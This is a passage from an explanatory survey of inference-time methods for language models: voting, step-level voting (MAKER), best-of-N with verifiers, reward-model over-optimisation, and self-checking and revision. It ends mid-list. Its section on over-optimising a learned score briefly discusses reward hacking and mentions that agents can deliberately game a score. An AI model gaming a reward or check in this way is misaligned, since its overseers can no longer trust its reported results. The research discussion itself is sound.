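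Bay and Yearick use the same formula, but only to work out how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's accuracy. They report that attempts at the same problem are close to independent, and that the correlation comes mainly from some problems being harder than others. On that account, the votes are separate draws, and voting fails because the model's most common answer is wrong. This seems the better description. It also fits the failure of the varied prompts, because a new strategy helps only if it changes the most common answer, not just how the model reaches it.

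Polling different models runs into a similar difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas random errors would match a third of the time with three wrong options to choose from. The vote also lost accuracy because weak models counted as much as strong ones.

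Choosing only strong models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors coincide more when they are individually accurate, and when they share a developer or architecture.

### Averaging out the mistakes of players

A single answer can also reflect a kind of vote. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues beat the players they imitated because sampling at a low temperature picks the move most common among those players.

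Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and one of five players knows the best move while the other four choose at random. The group as a whole plays the best move with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, and each other move with probability 8%. A model that imitates the group perfectly plays the best move 28% of the time at temperature 1, but almost every time near temperature 0. If different players know the best move in different positions, the model can beat all of them at low temperature.

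To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish, a strong chess program, rate the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was relatively large in a few positions, as one would expect if the low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders at critical moments. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

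The method fails when players make the same mistake. If the four uninformed players in the example all liked the same bad move, it would have 80% of the probability, and a low temperature would make the model play it every time. This fits the finding that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve, since its training games contained less varied moves in the positions common enough to compare. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Stronger players know things that weaker players don't, and averaging weaker players' moves can't supply that knowledge. The researchers therefore describe the effect as removing errors, and say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

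### Voting on every step

Voting helps far more when a task consists of many small steps that the model usually gets right. The Tower of Hanoi is a good example because one wrong move ruins the whole solution. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a system called MAKER to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER treats every move as a separate task. It gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then uses the winning position for the next move.

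If there are only two possible answers and the right one has probability p, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

We can see why by swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins, which gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, so the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original. This is true of every such sequence, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

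For a model that gets 99% of single steps right, the results are:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision on one step | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three to four adds about one vote per step, because the expected number of votes is roughly k/(2p − 1), where k is the required lead and p is the probability that a vote is correct. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per step.

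Voting on complete solutions would work far worse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 1,000 moves without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts, and the correct solution wins a vote only if it appears more often than any single wrong one.

For the real run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand moves. The formula gives a 99.9% chance of success at that rate, and the system made every move correctly.

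The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is the more likely one on every step. If the model had usually made the same wrong move in even one position, the run would have failed, and extra votes would have made failure more likely. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. Over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding any response that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, since both were signs of confused reasoning.

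MAKER also needs a task that someone has already split into steps. In this run, the researchers supplied the strategy, and a short description of the disks contained everything needed for the next step. The run is strong evidence that voting can make a model carry out a known procedure reliably, but it gives little evidence about whether a model can find the procedure. Few practical tasks are already divided into small decisions with one right answer each. Meyerson and colleagues have started to let models vote on how to divide a task as well, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

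### Agreement as a sign of confidence

An answer that wins 38 of 40 samples is usually more likely to be correct than one that wins 9 of 40, so a system can use the winner's share of the vote to decide which cases to pass to a person or a stronger model. But *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that as samples accumulate, this share approaches the probability that the model gives its most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With few samples, the share overestimates this probability on average, and with one sample it is always 100%.

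A more informative test is to ask the same question in several equivalent forms. For example, a model that tends to choose whichever option is listed second will give consistent answers until someone shuffles the options. This test exposes mistakes that depend on the form of a question, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats in every version.

Agreement can also save computation, because if the first ten answers are identical, the next 54 are unlikely to change the result. A 2023 rule called ASC draws answers one at a time and stops once confidence in the leading answer reaches 95%. Another rule, ESC, draws them in small groups and stops when a group is unanimous. For agents that act over many steps, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes CATTS, a method that takes extra samples where the votes are uncertain.

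In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design such a rule. For each problem, they first recorded 128 attempts by small Qwen3 models, along with the answer each attempt would have given after every 500 tokens. In their system, AutoTTS, the coding agent Claude Code then wrote programs that decide when to start, continue or abandon an attempt, and when to stop. The programs could replay the recorded attempts without calling the small models again, so five rounds of design took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

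The winning program tracks agreement among its attempts by keeping a running average of its confidence in the leading answer. It stops only when that average is high and isn't falling. When confidence stalls, it starts new attempts. It gives more computation to attempts that agree with the leading answer, and drops an attempt only after it has disagreed with that answer for several rounds.

On its economical setting, the program used about 69.5% fewer tokens than a 64-sample vote, with the same average accuracy (45.3% against 45.2%). Much of that saving was already available, however. On two mathematics contests that played no part in the design, ASC nearly matched or beat it for some models:

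| Model | 64-sample vote | ASC | AutoTTS (economical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 34.3%, 1,094k tokens | 34.3%, 594k | 38.6%, 344k |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 60.1%, 1,128k | 60.2%, 333k | 59.8%, 349k |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 62.8%, 1,196k | 62.8%, 486k | 61.1%, 379k |

AutoTTS was clearly better only for the smaller model in this table. Contests like these have about 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. The models all had 8 billion weights or fewer, so it's unclear how much the rule would save for a large one.

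### Checking linked questions against each other

Answers to different questions can be logically related, so comparing them allows a stricter check than repeating one question. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't, at least one figure is wrong. We can tell this without knowing whether the bill will pass. Similarly, the chance of rain on Saturday can't exceed the chance of rain at some point that weekend.

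Such links can sometimes correct a vote. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all have different ages, and someone asks a model three questions 100 times each: whether Ann is older than Ben, whether Ben is older than Cat, and whether Ann is older than Cat. The model answers yes 90, 80 and 45 times. Taking each majority separately gives yes, yes and no, which is impossible. Of the possible combinations, three yeses have the most support, with 90 + 80 + 45 = 215 votes. The next best is yes, no and no, with 90 + 20 + 55 = 165. The third answer therefore changes from no to yes, because its majority was much narrower than the other two.

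This works only if the confident answers are right. A model that has learned the wrong birth year for Ann can give consistent but wrong answers about her age at her wedding, her age at her death and the order of the three friends. A forecaster who gives 70% and 30% for a bill's success and failure passes the test even if the bill has almost no chance. Training a model on its own majority answers can make such mistakes more frequent. Catching them requires evidence from outside the model's own answers, such as Ann's birth certificate.

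## Scoring candidate answers and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling draws N candidate answers, scores each with a verifier, and returns the one with the highest score. Unlike a vote, this can return a correct answer that only one attempt in a hundred reaches, provided the verifier scores it highest. If the verifier only accepts or rejects candidates, the system can stop at the first accepted one.

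The system gets a problem right only if the pool contains a right answer and the verifier picks it. Across a whole test, this gives

accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy

where selection accuracy is the share of problems solved among those with at least one right answer in the pool. On the four-problem exam, voting solves two of the three problems that the model can solve at all. Its selection accuracy is therefore 67%, and its long-run score is 75% × 67% = 50%. Larger pools raise coverage, but they also contain more wrong answers that might fool the verifier, so selection accuracy can fall as N grows.

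### What a verifier has to go on

| Verifier | What it has to go on | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The rules of logic | Accepts a valid proof of a badly stated claim |
| Unit tests | The right outputs for chosen inputs | Passes code that fails on other inputs |
| Reward model | Examples of good and bad answers or steps | Overrates answers that resemble good ones |
| The model itself | What it already knows, plus the candidate | Overlooks errors |

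A verifier can also reject right answers, for example when a proof checker runs out of time on a valid proof. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that this does less harm than accepting wrong answers, because the system can keep sampling answers until a right one passes.

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) traces reward models for whole solutions to Cobbe and colleagues, who trained one in 2021 on examples labelled right or wrong. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues scored each step instead. Step scores can expose a solution that reaches the right number by a faulty argument, and they let a system abandon a bad attempt early. They also take more compute per candidate, so a system with a fixed compute budget can score fewer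 candidates.

### When wrong answers pass

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and a checker passes every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and all of them pass. Of the 950 wrong ones, 95 pass. So 50 of the 145 accepted answers are right, or about 34%. A system that returns the first accepted answer needs about seven attempts on average, and allowing it 7,000 attempts wouldn't make that answer any more reliable.

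In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the checker passes right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, an accepted answer is right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Reducing f from 10% to 1% raises the figure in the example from 34% to 84%. With f at 10%, the figure drops to 9% if the model solves the problem on only 1% of attempts. The same checker is therefore much less useful on harder problems or with a weaker model.

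Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of simple programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. One such program was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list, but it turned fractions into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

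For several of the weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o. More samples can't close that gap, because they only make it more likely that some program passes. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit on accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm of returning a wrong program. If a wrong program does c times as much harm as a right one does good, returning a program is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for computation. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.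 The decline was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Tests work much better as a filter when wrong answers rarely pass them. The best-known early case is Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 attempt at ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and gets two tries.

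Greenblatt had GPT-4o write Python programs that might express a puzzle's rule, with 2,048 programs per puzzle according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He ran each program on the example grids and compared the results with the known answers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, add that GPT-4o also revised the most promising programs that failed. The method solved 43% of 100 unpublished puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 5% when it produced the answer grid directly in one attempt.

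The examples can serve as tests because a program is unlikely to reproduce several whole grids by chance. But a program can fit all the examples and still implement the wrong rule, so they aren't a perfect verifier.

Sampling was only part of the reason accuracy jumped from 5% to 43%, because Greenblatt also switched from grids to programs, worked hard on the prompts and added revision. The effect of sampling is clearer from the fact that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% this way would take about 100 million programs per puzzle. They also noted that searches using no language model scored around 40% with similar computing budgets.

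Sampling many programs per puzzle remained useful with newer models. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 20.75% of a set of ARC puzzles with a single program, and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. With 6,000 programs per puzzle, an open model with 7 billion parameters solved more of the puzzles than GPT-4.1 did with one.

Later searches built more on their own partial successes. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one that evolved written instructions instead of programs and reached 79.6% with Grok 4. It lists another that reached 77.1% at about $2.56 per puzzle. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at the end of 2025 the best single model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and the best system that refined a model's answers scored 54% at about $30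 per puzzle.

Single models have since caught up. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original puzzles and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams using offline systems passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the previous year's winner scored 24%. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to discover the rules of small games by playing them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it when the model could keep its reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

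### How fast the best score rises

A verifier gives essays, plans and designs scores because their quality is a matter of degree. Suppose five drafts have scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A draft chosen at random scores 5.4 on average. Two drafts can be chosen in ten ways, and the better score is 9 in four of these pairs, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one, so keeping the better of two random drafts gives an average of 7.1. The average best score is 8.0 with three drafts, 8.6 with four and 9 with all five. Each extra draft adds less than the one before, with gains of 1.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4.

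For scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is a simple approximation. The chance that one score lies more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of N scores should lie near the level that about one score in N exceeds. Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/N gives t = √(2 ln N), so

expected best score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

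| Candidates | Gain by the formula | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.03σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 4.29σ | 3.85σ |

The approximation overestimates at these sizes, but it does show how the gains slow down. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds almost one standard deviation, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 0.6 and takes a hundred times as many extra candidates.

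These are gains in the verifier's score. If score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected gain in quality is ρ times as large, measured in standard deviations of quality. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers therefore raises expected quality by about 1.25 standard deviations. Extra candidates never make the result worse on average under this assumption, but in practice they can, because a learned score may stop tracking quality among the highest-scoring answers.

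### Over-optimising a learned score

A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and a search for high scores favours the answers it overrates. Selecting harder can then raise the score while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. (Agents can also game a score deliberately, as a later section describes.)

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller "proxy" models on its verdicts. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. For best-of-N, the change in the gold score followed

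d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers from the model's own. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For large N, the benefit αd grows roughly as √(ln N), as the expected best score does. The penalty βd² grows roughly as ln N, so it eventually overtakes the benefit.

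The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If quality peaks at 100 candidates, it would take about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Best-of-N therefore over-optimises slowly, and stopping somewhat late loses little quality. Training a model by reinforcement learning against the same proxy produced a similar rise and fall, but only with a larger shift in the distribution of answers.

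*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how good the reward model has to be. It relates performance to the amount of preference data, such as pairwise comparisons, used to train the proxy reward model. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The paper's scaling law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it held for both best-of-N and another way of favouring high-scoring answers.

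Yano and colleagues explain why extra candidates can hurt on problems with definite right answers. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The best right answer then scores about μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln N), and the best wrong one about μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln N). When N is small, the higher mean wins. As N grows, the larger spread wins. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the two are level at about

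N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For example, suppose right answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. The highest wrong-answer score catches up with the highest right-answer score at about 23 candidates, or at about 270,000 if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2. This difference may explain why some experiments show a decline and others never reach one. The formula is rough, since it ignores how many of the candidates are right.

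Yano and colleagues use a reward model's scores to decide when to stop sampling. They fit two bell curves to the scores, without knowing which answers are right, and assume that the curve with the higher average belongs to the right answers. If the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, that assumption fails, and picking the top-scoring answer from even a few samples does harm.

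### A model checking its own answers

No separate reward model is necessary if the base model can judge its own candidates. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested this at a large scale with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

1. The model answers each question 200 times at a high temperature.
2. It judges each answer up to 50 times. Each time, it rewrites the answer as a formal proof, looks for errors and gives a verdict of right or wrong. The share of "right" verdicts is the answer's score.
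3. If the leading answers score within five percentage points of one another and disagree, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The answer that wins the most pairings is the final one.

| Test | One answer | Vote over 200 | Self-checked best of 200 | o1-preview, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
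| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

The pool contained a correct answer for 11 of the 15 AIME problems. Self-checking picked the correct answer for eight of those problems, and voting did so for four. On one problem, 124 of the 200 attempts gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The model scored the correct solution at 98% and every attempt that answered 1 at 36% or less.

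Each figure comes from one run, so the narrow lead over OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview means little, but the lead over voting on the two LiveBench tests is larger. The full procedure uses about 130 million tokens per AIME problem, which cost roughly $650 at the time. Discarding weak candidates early cuts the cost to about $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checking cuts it to $12, but self-checking then did slightly worse than voting on MATH-500 and about the same on LiveBench Math.

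Comparing candidates helps because models tend to overlook an error when they read a solution on its own, but judge the solution better once they know where to look. Two solutions that reach different answers must diverge somewhere, and at least one of them probably goes wrong there. On MATH-500, the top three candidates averaged nearly 90%, so judging them separately hardly distinguished them. Self-checking solved 467 problems with the comparison step but only 457 without it, which was fewer than the vote solved.

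A larger pool also made selection more accurate on questions with a right answer in the pool. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer that is easier to recognise because its argument is clear and complete. This is the favourable case in Yano and colleagues' analysis, where the best right answers improve faster than the best wrong ones.

Without such a procedure, the models of the time were poor at checking solutions. On a set of hard cases left over from these experiments, GPT-4o recognised only 31% of wrong solutions as wrong. When shown a right and a wrong solution together, it identified them correctly 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The figures for o1-preview were 69% and 85%, so training a model to reason seems to improve its checking too.

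### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Self-checking relies on the generation-verification gap, which varies with the kind of question. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving one, but checking a date from memory requires much the same knowledge as supplying it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish gaps in computation, factual knowledge and aesthetic judgement, and study the factual kind.

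Researchers taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it, and with enough training the gap usually closed. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed faster than recognition. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact, the models gave the new answer if asked directly, but accepted both the old and the new one as true. Such a model can't reliably choose between the two answers by judging which is true.

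GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could neither recall nor recognise the numbers from many lottery draws, but it could do both for well-documented events. Its performance on basketball games from around 2013 fell in between. It recalled the final score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If those rates applied to its own guesses, 87% of the guesses it accepted would be right.

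That is probably too optimistic, because a model's wrong guesses are likely to be ones it rates as plausible. On questions about weekly music charts, models were better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre didn't test best-of-N, but they found that more reasoning made little difference to recall or to overall checking accuracy, which makes sense if the problem is missing knowledge.

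### Checking one requirement at a time

*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores candidate answers by searching for evidence, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. It does this for questions that require long web searches, where a wrong answer often meets most of the conditions. The system splits the question into separate requirements. For each candidate, it looks for evidence on every requirement and labels the requirement supported, contradicted or not found. The score is the share of requirements that are supported, and the search stops early if a candidate meets them all.

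Scoring four attempts per question and keeping the best raised GPT-5 mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 59.2% to 67.4%. Voting reached only 60.1%, and picking the answer with the highest self-reported confidence reached 65.8%. When at least one attempt was right, the system picked a right answer 90.7% of the time. This implies that about 74% of questions had a right attempt (67.4% / 90.7%), so a perfect verifier would have added only about seven points. The other quarter of the questions needed more or better attempts.

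Accuracy on the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus kept rising, from 49.5% with one attempt to 70% with 16, while accuracy with voting barely changed. At 12 attempts, GPT-5 mini overtook a single answer from the larger GPT-5. When the researchers made the scoring less strict by counting "not found" as "supported", accuracy with four attempts fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely better than with one.

Checking every requirement for every candidate can take a lot of compute. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, treat each check as a noisy measurement that uses a known amount of compute, and choose which candidate and which requirement to check next. One clear failure disqualifies a candidate, whereas accepting it takes enough evidence on every requirement. The method therefore concentrates on candidates that look like they need little compute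 to confirm, and repeats a check until there is strong evidence that the average score is above a set threshold.

This limits the chance of accepting any candidate whose true average score is too low. The guarantee covers only random errors in checking. If a checker makes the same mistake about an answer every time, repeating the check makes the system more confident in the wrong verdict.

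## Criticising and revising an answer

Voting and best-of-N can only return an answer that some attempt has already reached. Revision can produce a new one:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A critic looks for faults. The critic may be the same model with a different prompt, another model, or a program that runs tests.
3. The model reads the question, its answer and the criticism, and writes a new answer.
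4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the critic has no more objections or the system reaches a limit on rounds.

The danger is that a revision can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model to write, criticise and revise each answer. Examples in the prompt taught the model to write criticism that points to a specific fault and suggests a remedy. When one program added up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model criticised the loop as slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it used in the next draft. The prompt for each revision contained all the earlier drafts and criticisms, and there were at most four rounds.

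When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, its preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain to weak criticism, because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics was more than five points.

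*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to whole attempts at a task. An agent tries the task, an evaluator reports success or failure, and the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The agent then starts again, usually with its last one to three lessons in the prompt. In a text-based simulation of 134 household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, the agent followed a simple rule. It gave up and wrote a lesson after repeating an action with the same result more than three times or taking more than 30 actions. Over 12 tries, agents with lessons completed 130 of the 134 tasks. Agents that started again without lessons stopped improving after about six tries, so the lessons helped beyond the effect of extra attempts.

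Self-Refine uses only the model's own criticism, whereas Reflexion usually adds information from outside the model. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, that information was whether the agent's answer matched the official one, which a real user wouldn't know.

### When revision pays

Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability p. Revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and damages a share d of the right ones. It therefore turns (1 − p)r of all answers from wrong to right and pd from right to wrong, and accuracy changes by

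(1 − p)r − pd

This is positive only when p is below r/(r + d). Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives counts for one model that gained and one that lost:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (p) | 1,049 of 1,319 (79.5%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Wrong answers repaired (r) | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
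| Right answers damaged (d) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Break-even accuracy, r/(r + d) | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| Change in accuracy | +6.5 points | −1.1 points |

Llama was over six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a right one. It still lost accuracy, because it started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 79.5%, it would have gained about 2.8 points. A more accurate model therefore needs a critic that damages a smaller share of right answers to break even.

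If r and d stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would approach r/(r + d), and each round would multiply the remaining distance by 1 − r − d. The first model would go from 79.5% to 86.0%, then 89.2%, and eventually 92.0%. In practice, later rounds probably achieve less, since the errors that survive the first round tend to be hard for the model to detect.

Revision makes a right answer wrong only if the critic wrongly flags the answer and the model then changes it. A critic with access to the right answer never wrongly flags it, so d is zero and revision can't lower accuracy, however poor the model's judgement is.

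### The case against self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran up to two rounds of revision in two ways. In one, they followed earlier studies and stopped as soon as the answer was right, which is how some of the early successes came about. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Stopping when right | Model decides |
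|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

We can learn little about reasoning from the second column of results. The common-sense questions have five options each, so someone who learns that their first choice was wrong, and then guesses twice among the other four, will find the answer half the time. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%. When GPT-3.5 had to decide without being told whether its first choice was wrong, the request to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards other plausible options.

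Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, which asks for a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the request for criticism did. With the original prompt, Self-Refine had raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. With a clearer first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revising it reduced that to 75.1%.

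Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and found both flaws in several well-known papers. They concluded that no study had shown a model improving its answers through its own prompted criticism, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. For example, a list of politicians born in New York can be checked one name at a time. Models could generally use reliable criticism when they got it, so the main difficulty was producing it.

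### Newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five more recent models and no outside feedback. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

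On multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, which are harder to check, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20% on expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. It abandoned 63% of its right answers and corrected 17% of its wrong ones, but its score rose because it had few right answers to lose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34.2% on the same questions, gained about one point.

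So the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is no longer true in general, while Kamoi and colleagues' exception for easily checked tasks has held up well. But Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, so their results don't show that revision works better than using the same computation for more attempts.

Zhang's larger survey is less encouraging. Across 29 open models, some of them from 2024, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. On the yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request on these questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the wordings that pushed harder for a change lowered it more.

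One remedy is to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. With such a filter, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.0% on the reading questions, against 80.8% without revision and 72.3% when it always revised. But the filter can miss large gains. Always revising would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7% on questions about cause and effect, but with the filter it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the filter results exploratory because some data needed to confirm that the test was independent is missing.

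### Feedback from outside

A model can run a program to find out things it didn't know, such as which input failed and with what error message. If the tests capture what the program should do, a correct program passes them all, so no false failure leads the model to change it. Huang and colleagues accept that revision works under these conditions. In a weaker version, the model also writes the tests, so only the results of running the code come from outside the model. Reflexion did this on HumanEval and reached 91%, where GPT-4 had scored 80%.

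Nolasque and colleagues built a system that answers questions about financial reports and uses a rule-based checker. The checker didn't know the right answer, but it tested whether the cited figures existed, the arithmetic worked, and the units and dates matched. With the largest token budgets, GPT-5.4 mini got about 44% of questions right with planning, checking and repairs, and about 40% in a single call. Repairs can explain only part of this gap, because the system also planned its searches and could draft several candidate answers, and it attempted repairs in only 12% to 19% of cases with budgets of 8,000 tokens or more.

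### Repeating a strict check

No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so the critic has to be a model. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, made up for the critic's mistakes by using it many times. (This is a different Huang.) Their system works as follows:

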